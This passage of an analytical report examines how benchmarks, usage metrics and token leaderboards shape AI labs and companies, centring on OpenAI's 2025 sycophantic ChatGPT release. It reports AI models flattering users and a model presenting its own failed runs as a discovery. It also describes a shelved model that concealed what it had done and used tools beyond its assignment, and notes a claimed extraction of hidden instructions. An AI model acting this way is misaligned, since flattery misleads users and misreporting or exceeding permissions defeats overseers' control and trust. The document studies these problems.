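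The research group Epoch AI also reviews benchmarks for flaws. In its latest batch of eight, it graded three as flawed and could verify only one, while the other four didn't provide enough information for a verdict (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A lab that wants to use benchmarks responsibly therefore has to do much of the checking itself.

### How benchmarks narrowed the field

A lab can treat each benchmark skeptically and still choose its research by what benchmarks reward. The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson make this argument about the whole field in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), which draws on interviews and a computational analysis of AI research. By their account, AI researchers worked much as other scientists did until the late 1980s, exploring different ideas and relying on one another's judgment to decide what counted as progress.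 When the results disappointed the field's backers, funding collapsed. The American government then pushed researchers to work on tasks of military and commercial interest and to judge that work in a new way, by how accurately a system performed on a shared set of examples.

Benchmarking succeeded by its own standard. Newcomers could join the field quickly because they knew which scores they had to beat, and funders could see what their money produced. Koch and Peterson argue that it also made the field conservative. An idea that might have been better in ten years usually scored worse at first, so researchers had little reason to pursue it. Most of them converged on ever-larger neural networks, and problems that benchmarks didn't measure, such as explaining a system's decisions or limiting its energy use, received less attention. Nguyen's account of value swamping predicts something similar,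 because large groups agree most easily on goals that everyone can count.

The history doesn't establish that benchmarks alone made larger networks dominant. These networks may have taken over because they worked, and a field that judged progress differently could also have adopted them. Koch and Peterson acknowledge the achievements and even see them as a challenge to the belief that science needs free exploration. It is harder to know what researchers would have discovered on the paths they abandoned, which benchmark scores can't measure.

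Sadeghi and colleagues looked for the same pressure in individual researchers' work. They interviewed eight graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in computer science, recruited through the University of Waterloo in Canada and by personal referral. All eight distrusted leaderboards, and seven knew that companies could game fixed benchmarks, but they still used rankings as a rough guide. One called a ranking "a prior to somehow limit my search space." Seven relied mainly on recommendations from people they knew.

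This resembles controlled use, but the study's main finding needs some caution. Five of the eight interviewees had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, so it is odd to describe all eight as continuing to use rankings they distrusted. The interviewers also showed them examples, so some of their opinions may have formed during the interview.

Researchers' accounts differed by subfield. All three in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that produced today's chatbots, said reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the top-scoring models. One called this a tradition. Another participant recalled reviewers asking why a project had not used a larger model, although a university could not afford to run one. Researchers in human-computer interaction, privacy and computer systems felt no such pressure. Work in privacy and computer systems could be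 judged on a mathematical proof instead.

The pattern fits Christin's view that institutions determine how much a metric matters. It also resembles the law deans' situation, because a researcher who thinks a ranking is unreliable must still satisfy a reviewer who asks about it in order to publish. However, none of the eight participants worked at a large AI company, and with at most three from any subfield, the study can't show how common these experiences are.

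### Theorems that no one could memorize

A strong reply to this criticism is that in 2026, models that scored near the maximum on the hardest mathematics benchmarks also proved major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model of that name, lists a score of 98 percent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. OpenAI reports that by then the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems.

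A new proof of an open problem avoids almost every fault in the benchmarks described above. The model can't have memorized the solution, because none existed. Whether voters like the proof's tone doesn't affect its validity, and a lab gains nothing by entering 27 versions and hiding the failures, because one correct proof is enough. The test for gaming is whether an independent measure of the same ability also rises. In mathematics it clearly did, so the rising scores reflected real ability and not just leaked questions and selective reporting.

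The proofs are weaker evidence of what the labs were aiming for. A lab that worked only toward higher mathematics scores would also produce a model that proves theorems, provided the scores measured mathematics well. The same difficulty arises with subscriptions at the *Times*.

Mathematics is also unusually well suited to benchmarks, because a correct answer is easy to recognize and is most of what people want from it. A model that does well in mathematics may not do as well at other work. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 167.

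### Scores and office work

Epoch AI has also used its own work to test whether high scores carry over to ordinary jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 everyday tasks, such as designing graphics, drafting short research articles and planning experiments, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They consider this a failure because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

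A benchmark would seldom catch some of the mistakes. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their response length too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, but its chart was so crowded that it was hard to read.

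In November Epoch repeated the comparison with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for an employee. Even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index could not yet do this work unsupervised.

The standard is demanding, though, and Epoch makes it harder as models improve. It dropped a basic charting task from the evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step in its own work. Removing tasks that models can do keeps the test useful, but models may then take over more of the job while still failing the remaining tasks. The test also covers only one research group's work, which is a small sample of the economy.

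The gap between scores and work also does not prove that labs have been chasing scores. Hong and colleagues offer several explanations for it. Benchmarks tend to compare AI with earlier AI rather than with people, and they favor tasks that are easy to grade. Both would be true even if every lab used its benchmarks honestly. Only their third explanation, that labs sometimes train models to the test, concerns what labs are trying to do. The gap shows that the scores are an incomplete proxy for work, but other evidence is needed to show that an institution has stopped caring about the difference.

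### What only fieldwork could show

That evidence would have to come from inside the labs. Singh and colleagues describe one decision that an ethnographer could watch. Near the end of development, a lab usually has to choose which of several candidate models to release, and each is better at something different. A clear lead on a leaderboard like the Arena can tip the choice. Several of the researchers build models at Cohere, so they probably know such decisions firsthand, but they don't report how often leaderboard rank determines the choice.

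A researcher present when a lab chose between candidate models could note whether anyone argued for the one with the lower score, why, and whether they ever won. The researcher might also learn which projects the lab had stopped because they raised no benchmark, and whether a good result counted toward a promotion or bonus. Petre learned of Gawker's pay rule by asking, and the rule explained more than the traffic figures did. The published record of AI labs has almost nothing comparable. It consists mainly of finished models and the scores companies chose to announce.

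Labs would understandably object to such a visitor, since unreleased models are trade secrets and rivals would want to know which experiments had failed. Chartbeat had similar worries and still let Petre in, under conditions that a lab could copy. People in a lab might also behave better while someone was taking notes, but that would be hard to keep up for months, especially during a hectic launch.

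LMArena could provide some of the missing evidence without any fieldwork, because it has the scores of the variants that companies tested privately and never released. If labs nearly always released the variant that voters liked best, they would appear to be choosing by leaderboard score. If they often released a lower-scoring one instead, they must have been judging their models by something else.

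## Do usage metrics override AI labs' own standards?

In April 2025 OpenAI chose among several versions of the model behind ChatGPT. In a trial, users liked one version best and came back to it more often, but the staff responsible for the chatbot's tone thought something was wrong with it. OpenAI released that version and withdrew it within days. The company published an explanation, and *The New York Times* later interviewed more than 40 of its current and former employees, so outsiders know more about this choice than about most decisions inside AI labs.

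### How OpenAI began to count its users

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a newspaper investigation, that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that the tracking was controversial. Researchers had judged their work by whether a demonstration impressed people, and Turley recalled them asking why it would matter if anybody used the thing. By April 2025, the rate at which users came back each day or week had become an important measure.

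Newsroom ethnographers seldom had such a clear account of the time before dashboards. But the old standard was not much closer to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI able to outthink people at almost all tasks) benefited humanity. An impressive image generator does little to advance that mission. Turley could fairly have answered that if users return, at least somebody finds the product worth using.

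OpenAI had once restricted the use of its technology for the sake of users. In 2020, Replika, an AI companion app, ran on OpenAI's models, and some staff began to worry about how attached its users were becoming. Others thought adults should decide for themselves. The two companies eventually parted, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for adult content. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Replika was only one customer, but by 2025 the returning users were ChatGPT's own, and OpenAI needed billions of dollars from investors who expected the number of users to grow.

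### When users' approval trains the model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates ChatGPT. The model writes answers to prompts, and software rates each answer by several reward signals, then adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

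The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In an example with invented scores that shows how the balance can tip, someone asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 8 out of 10 on the primary signal and 5 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9.

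| Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 33 percent | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 40 percent | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Training favors candor until approval makes up a third of the total, then favors flattery. This suggests how OpenAI could have tested each change separately and found nothing wrong. If approval starts at 10 percent and each of three changes adds 12 percentage points, any one change raises it to only 22 percent, and training still favors candor. All three together raise it to 46 percent, past the one-third threshold. OpenAI did not give its real weights, but it wrote that the changes had looked beneficial individually.

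The buttons were probably not the only cause. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted OpenAI's hidden instructions to the model, including a line about matching the user's "vibe." If the line was genuine, somebody at OpenAI wrote it, and that part of the problem could have arisen without a metric. OpenAI's first remedy was to change the hidden instructions.

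### The decision to release

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, in which different users get different versions and the company compares their behavior. A version that staff came to call HH won. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

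HH also had to go through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in extravagant language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

OpenAI says it considered holding back an update with good test results because of testers' subjective impressions alone, but launched it because the users who tried the model had responded well. It finished releasing the update, called HH, on Friday, April 25, and users immediately complained about the flattery. One jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the hidden instructions on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about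 a day.

OpenAI's Model Spec, as quoted by Fortune, already stated that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them," but the company had no sycophancy test in its release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a rival lab, had developed one in 2022. OpenAI's safety tests could stop a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The company used its tests for deception and hallucination (made-up facts) more to track progress than to block a release. The testers who disliked HH therefore had only their impressions to set against several favorable numbers, and no rule gave their judgment priority.

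### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI and the *Times* disagree most about how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The newspaper's sources say a team had identified the excessive validation and was discussing it as sycophancy. Managers missed a hint by OpenAI's account, but by the sources' account they released a model despite a warning that it broke a written rule. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion never reached the formal test results, and OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time.

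OpenAI and the *Times* also describe the trial differently. OpenAI wrote that users seemed to like the model and that it generally measures usage patterns, among other things, in such trials. The *Times* reported that users were more likely to return daily with HH. Return rates matter more commercially than thumbs-up ratings, so if they influenced the decision, HH is a clearer case of a usage metric overriding a standard.

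A third difference is in the version OpenAI went back to, which the company described as more balanced. The *Times* identifies it as GG, an update from late March, and reports that it was sycophantic too. Altman, the chief executive, had posted that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too "sycophant-y." Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG, even after the public had noticed the problem, because an older version would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. This suggests that measures of technical performance, and not only usage metrics, could override a rule against flattery.

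OpenAI's account also became more candid within days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But people in the trial had also returned to HH more often, so a company that ignored thumbs ratings and looked only at return rates would still have chosen it.

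### An editor who can be outvoted

Editors at *The Sun* rejected software that recommended placing Katy Perry above the election of a pope. OpenAI's testers had less power than those editors, since they could object to HH but apparently couldn't stop it. Their managers had to decide whether to trust the testers' judgment or the trial. The *Slate* editor who began to doubt a headline after seeing the traffic was in a similar position to those managers, because good or bad figures can make a professional opinion look like a matter of taste.

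The stakes were also higher. A bad homepage choice affects one story for a few hours, but the update changed how ChatGPT talked to its roughly 500 million weekly users on every subject.

More importantly, a newsroom dashboard changes journalism only if somebody acts on it. A Gawker writer saw that stories about animal friendships did well and wrote another one. OpenAI used feedback from the buttons in training, so users' approval changed ChatGPT's answers directly. Staff could still believe that a chatbot shouldn't flatter people while their training process made it do so. A critic quoted by Fortune worried that OpenAI had deployed a model with goals clearly different from those it wanted.

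The software that orders parts of the *Times* homepage is the nearest newsroom equivalent to ChatGPT's training, because it also learns from readers' behavior. But it only arranges articles that reporters have already written, while ChatGPT's training changes what the chatbot writes.

An ethnographer who interviewed everyone at OpenAI could therefore find their values unchanged and miss the change in the product. A flattering chatbot also does not show that its makers had come to value flattery. The release of HH is better evidence about OpenAI's priorities than its training is, because people chose to release it knowing that testers had doubts.

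### What an average leaves out

Another weakness of usage figures was that the users who raised them most were also the most likely to be doing badly, which OpenAI was in a position to know. In the fall of 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely people may turn to a chatbot more.

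After August 2025, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, which would be 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million. If a new version doubled that rate in a trial group of 100,000, another 70 people would show these signs, too few to noticeably lower the group's average satisfaction. If those 70 people began using the chatbot every day, the new version's usage figures would rise slightly.

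The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of these cases. They are evidence about a longer series of agreeable versions, including the one OpenAI restored.

### What OpenAI says it optimizes for

A little over three months after the rollback, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company said it cared more about whether users left having done what they came for, and did not measure success by time spent or clicks. It added that spending less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

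This is a much better policy than Gawker's pay rule. But OpenAI also wrote that it tracks how regularly people come back, and it took repeat visits as a sign that the chatbot is useful, even though the April trial had just shown otherwise. People come back for good answers, company or praise, and the return rate doesn't distinguish between these reasons. OpenAI also argued that people will keep subscribing if ChatGPT genuinely helps them, much as the *Times* argued that subscriptions would reward excellent journalism.

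A company that means this statement should accept a change that helps people even if fewer of them return. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, came close to testing this. It validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. OpenAI's published safety report for GPT-5, called a system card, also included results from a sycophancy test.

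Some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could make the chatbot friendlier again. Customers could soon choose a personality, such as candid or quirky. The company may have been partly justified in revising its goals, because most adults who want a warmer chatbot are in no danger from one. But events inside the company that month make it harder to believe that respect for users' choices was the only reason.

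### Code orange and code red

OpenAI marks a problem's urgency as yellow, orange or red, according to Quartz. In October 2025 Turley declared a "code orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to the company's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he called the competitive pressure the greatest OpenAI had ever faced and wrote that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

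If the reporters' sources described the message accurately, the head of ChatGPT treated users' less enthusiastic response to a safer model as a problem to solve, two months after OpenAI had written that its goal wasn't to hold people's attention. This matters more than the target itself, since most consumer companies want more customers and OpenAI could have attracted them by making ChatGPT faster.

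Altman followed with a "code red" memo on December 1, just after Google released a strong new version of its Gemini model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT. Much of what he asked for was ordinary improvement, such as speed, reliability and answers to a wider range of questions. But *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that he also told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals." These include the one-click feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. One person who had worked on that model said the earlier shift toward such feedback had given daily use "a 'wow' bump" on internal dashboards.

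Altman reportedly thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of this method and could now have the benefits. He may have been right, since OpenAI by then had tests it had lacked in April. But it was returning to a source of training data that it knew could raise use while lowering honesty. The memo also addressed leaderboards. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, quotes Altman as writing that OpenAI should be at the top of "things like LM arena."

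To make room for this work, Altman postponed advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*, point out that OpenAI had been counting on some of these for revenue as it tried to break even by 2030. Gawker seldom had to choose between traffic and income, because advertisers paid for the traffic. Altman put use ahead of income, at least for the eight weeks the code red was due to last. The delay can be explained more simply as an investment than as a sign that use had become a goal in itself, since a chatbot that loses its users can't earn money from advertisements.

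Investors also had reasons to watch the user figures. OpenAI aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, about 25 percent more than it had that fall. It missed that target, and in early 2026 it also missed several monthly sales targets. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), these misses added to worries inside the company about paying for its computing infrastructure.

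In January 2026, after a short hold on advertising, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT and repeated that it did not optimize for time spent in the product. Advertising makes that promise harder to keep, because each extra conversation is another chance to show an ad. Personal agents may have the opposite effect. An agent that books a doctor's appointment while its user is at work can be very useful without bringing the user back to the screen, so a company that sells agents has a reason to look for a better measure than visits.

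By August 2026 OpenAI was more worried about Anthropic. Anthropic's coding tool had become a favorite of software developers, and its reported annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) reports that OpenAI began winding down side projects, including its video app, Sora. This would have been difficult for a company that had come to value popularity among consumers for its own sake. OpenAI seems to have shifted its focus from one kind of customer to another as the rewards changed.

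### The model OpenAI did not release

In its account of the April mistake, OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. In September 2026 it did hold back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for deception. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the model was due in October. It was meant to improve on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

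Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra in an interview with *The Wall Street Journal*. According to Gangwar's (2026) summary in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model did not follow instructions closely enough, concealed what it had and hadn't done, and used outside tools and services beyond its assignment without asking. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day.

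This is the best evidence that OpenAI's standards had gained influence since HH. In 2025, OpenAI mostly used its deception tests to track progress. Seventeen months later, while the company was racing Anthropic, poor results on deception helped stop a release it had planned for the following month.

This was still an easier decision than HH. Users liked being flattered, but a business does not want an agent that lies about its work or opens applications without permission, so holding the model back served both OpenAI's standards and its commercial interests. None of the reports mentions a trial in which users preferred the shelved model. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier and could keep selling it. The decision shows that OpenAI will hold back a more capable model, but not whether it would hold back a more popular one.

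An earlier pause has similar limits. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped some model work after finding that its upcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic had just insisted its own precautions were solid enough to continue, and that both companies were preparing for expected stock market listings. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). In 2025 the company's rules already formally covered severe risks of this kind, but not flattery.

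### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, warned after the HH episode that other companies' models faced the same pressure toward flattery, and VentureBeat reports that he named Microsoft's Copilot as an example. The companies differ in how much they have published about the problem and in how much they earn from consumers' habits.

Anthropic has written the most about this. Besides Anthropic's 2022 test, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites the company's 2023 study, which found that the models that labs train to predict human preferences sometimes rate a convincing, sycophantic answer above a correct one. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about the user would be. Like OpenAI, Anthropic thus assumes that people can come back for a good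 reason, but it emphasizes why they come back rather than whether they do.

Anthropic also has less to lose from restraint. Kahn and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic had 40 percent of the business market in late 2025, against 27 percent for OpenAI. OpenAI disputed the estimate, which came from an investor in Anthropic. A company that sells mainly to businesses has less commercial reason to care whether a lonely person opens its chatbot every evening. It may be under just as much pressure to raise other numbers, such as revenue.

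Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced with its third-quarter 2025 results that the Gemini app had 650 million monthly users, up from 450 million in July. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. A monthly count includes people who opened the app only once that month, so the gap between the two was wider than it looks. Mark Zuckerberg told shareholders in May 2025 that Meta's AI assistant had reached a billion monthly users.

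Figures like these show what companies want investors to notice, not what happens when Google's or Meta's testers dislike a version that users prefer. No account of such a decision at either company is as detailed as the one OpenAI gave of HH. Ranking OpenAI below its rivals on this evidence would be a mistake, because most of the case against it comes from what it openly disclosed and from leaks from the company.

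### Which step the record supports

On the five-step scale, the evidence for a response to incentives is strong. OpenAI needed users to justify its valuation, executives set a target for user numbers, and the company changed its priorities when competitors threatened its position. This was not gaming in the ordinary sense, because nobody falsified the figures and users did prefer HH. But the training process had the same effect, because it raised users' approval without making the answers more helpful.

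The decision to release HH looks like application capture. OpenAI kept its rule against flattery, but managers let users' reactions decide whether the model was good enough. OpenAI's later claim that return visits show usefulness has the same form. But as at Gawker, so much depended on the numbers that incentives could also explain the decision. Managers may also have trusted the trial's results because the trial was systematic and the objection was vague, and the way they judged models may not have lastingly changed. There is little evidence of wholesale capture, since OpenAI publicly called the launch the wrong decision and later shelved a model over its conduct.

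Different parts of OpenAI were probably at different steps. Model Behavior's April check was controlled use, but the people who made the final decision did not follow its advice. The safety staff who tested GPT-6.1 Astra had more success.

OpenAI's explanation and the accounts of the *Times*'s sources have predictable biases. OpenAI wrote its explanation to restore trust, and described a failure of tests and processes, which a company can fix without questioning its goals. Its admission that it overrode its testers is more credible than the rest because it was embarrassing. Some of the *Times*'s sources spoke with OpenAI's approval, while others insisted on anonymity because they feared for their jobs. People who lose an argument also have more reason to describe it to a reporter. Several of the sources agreed on the main facts, but they could report what managers decided more reliably than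 why they decided it.

Retellings tend to state motives more firmly than the original reporting did. The *Times* wrote that performance metrics "won out over vibes," a description of which evidence prevailed. The Decoder summarized the same investigation in *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* and wrote that management approved the release "to prioritize engagement metrics," a purpose that the original reporting did not establish.

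The public also knows about HH because it failed so visibly. OpenAI wrote that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but the record covers the argument over only one launch. HH was an exception if testers had objected to several earlier versions and usually prevailed, but if they had objected each time and lost to the trial results, usage metrics had been overriding the company's standards long before users complained.

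## Does measuring AI use change the goals of the institutions that use it?

By 2026 many of the companies that buy AI were also tracking how much each employee used it. Most counted tokens, the units of text that AI companies use to measure and bill for use. A token is about three-quarters of a word. Some companies ranked their staff on leaderboards. Running up one's count to look productive soon became known as tokenmaxxing.

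### Why managers count tokens

Managers want to know whether AI improves the work, but they often settle for less informative measures. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo to Amazon's software engineers, Terkowitz (2026) explains that parts of Amazon used token counts, adoption of AI tools and numbers of code changes because long-term results arrive late and are hard to measure or separate from other trends.

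A token count avoids these difficulties. It is exact, and the vendor has to keep it anyway for billing. It is also nearly immediate. At Salesforce, a business software company, a small program on each engineer's Mac updated that person's spending every 15 minutes, according to Gergely in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers.

A token count measures how much AI an employee consumes. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* compares judging employees this way to judging a truck driver by how much gas the truck burns. A programmer who thinks for ten minutes and then changes one line uses far fewer tokens than one whose AI agent rewrites the whole file six times.

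AI vendors gain when measured use rises. *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Anthropic replaced a flat fee with charges based on use, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman has described a future in which people buy intelligence "on a meter." Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that run most AI models, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 a year didn't use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. Chartbeat also charged more for bigger numbers, but its clients could earn money from a bigger audience.

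Some employers also had a financial stake in AI use. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had invested heavily in the technology they were urging their staff to use, and that Anthropic's rising valuation accounted for nearly half of Amazon's latest reported profits. However, Gil Luria, an analyst she interviewed, doubted that these companies' own employees made up an outsized share of AI revenue.

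### Meta and Amazon

In April 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that a Meta employee had built a ranking of employees' AI use called "Claudeonomics," after Anthropic's Claude models. It covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend." In 30 days the staff used 60.2 trillion tokens, an average of about 708 million each. Nobody reads or writes that much in a month, so most of it must have been text that AI agents processed while working on their own.

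Estimates of the cost vary widely. Gergely put it at $900 million at Anthropic's public prices, but thought Meta might have paid more than $100 million after discounts. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) used a lower price of $5 per million tokens, at which the top user's 281 billion tokens would have cost $1.4 million. At that price, the company's total would be about $300 million.

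The Decoder reports that some employees left agents running for hours to pad their numbers. Engineers at Meta told Gergely that the people at the top were producing throwaway work, and that anyone could see this by looking up their prompts. One said that careless AI-written code seemed to have caused some outages.

The ranking came down within two days of the news. A notice on the page said it was removed because somebody had shared its data outside the company, and Meta told Fortune that the employee had removed it without being asked. Gergely attributes the removal to a backlash on social media. By either account, publicity ended the ranking, but Meta kept a separate official dashboard of engineers' token use. The company's head of personnel had already told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, so the pressure to use AI didn't depend on an employee's side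 project.

Amazon employees ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard called Kirorank, the *Financial Times* reported in May. Amazon had told them that token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching anyway. They had some reason to worry, since managers can remember the counts even if formal reviews exclude them. One employee told 404 Media, a technology news site, about cheating after management complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough.

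Amazon closed Kirorank within weeks. It told staff that the board had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use, but employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. Tilo (2026) reports in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* that the company's public statement instead described the board as a test version that had never been a formal or approved tool.

### Microsoft and Uber

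Microsoft had run a token ranking since January. Gergely found some of the company's most senior engineers in the top five and vice presidents in the top 20. Engineers that senior had generally written little code, and the vice presidents spent most of the day in meetings. AI may have let them build things again, or they may have wanted others to see them using it, and their token counts fit either explanation.

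A fairly new engineer there admitted to tokenmaxxing out of fear of losing the job rather than to top the ranking. The engineer asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered, which took ten times as long as reading it, and had the AI build prototypes of features nobody intended to use. The engineer also gave the agent tasks that would have been quicker to do by hand, and would "then watch it fail."

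In May Microsoft began canceling most of its direct licenses for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Fortune (2026) attributes the decision to employees' heavy use of the tool. Microsoft moved its engineers to GitHub Copilot, which it owns. The move changed who received the money, but it is unclear what happened to the ranking.

Uber ranked teams by their total use of AI tools. By March, 84 percent of its roughly 5,000 engineers were using Claude Code, up from 32 percent, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s quiet Claude Code retreat and the real cost of enterprise AI*. Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. Its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told Bratton (2026) that he was "back to the drawing board" (*Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*). The company then limited spending on these tools to $1,500 a month per employee.

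By August, Naga had announced the end of "the so-called tokenmaxxing era." He said Uber had quadrupled the number of employees using the most advanced AI tools and reduced its cost per token (Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*). It did so partly by reusing stored prompts and showing engineers what their work cost by the hour. He did not say whether Uber was using more computing than before. If four times as many people each used as many tokens as earlier users had, the bill would fall only if the cost per token dropped by more than 75 percent.

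Of the four cases, Uber provides the weakest evidence of gaming. The Next Web argues that engineers used the tools constantly because the tools were good, and that this exhausted the budget. A budget can run out because a leaderboard caused waste, a product was popular, or somebody planned badly.

### How a token board differs from a traffic board

These rankings closely resemble the Big Board that hung in Gawker's office. Both publicly display a changing number that people feel drawn to. They differ mainly in who can raise the number and who pays for it.

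| Feature | Newsroom traffic board | Token leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Visits by readers | An employee's own use of a tool |
| Who can raise it | Readers, whom a writer must attract | The employee, alone and at any time |
| Effect on the institution's finances | Brings in advertising revenue | Adds to the bill |
| Formal rewards | At Gawker, bonuses and continued employment | Mostly titles and badges |
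| Informal pressure | Pride, and comparison with colleagues | Fear of seeming slow to adopt AI |
| Who supplies the figures | An analytics company | The AI vendor, or the employer's own records |
| How long it lasted | Years | At Meta and Amazon, months at most |

A token count is much easier to game than web traffic. A Gawker writer who wanted more traffic still had to interest readers, and often failed, whereas an Amazon employee could be sure of raising the token count by starting an agent on a pointless task.

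The expense also explains why the token boards ended so quickly. Gawker's owner made money from traffic even when he disliked the stories that brought it in, so he could put up with the damage for years. Extra tokens cost the employer money from the first day. In ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026), Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, gives the example of a firm with 20,000 developers who each use $200 of tokens a month, for a total of $4 million. Wang said clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. At that pace, the same firm would be paying $32 million a month after half a year. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June, AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were all limiting employees' use.

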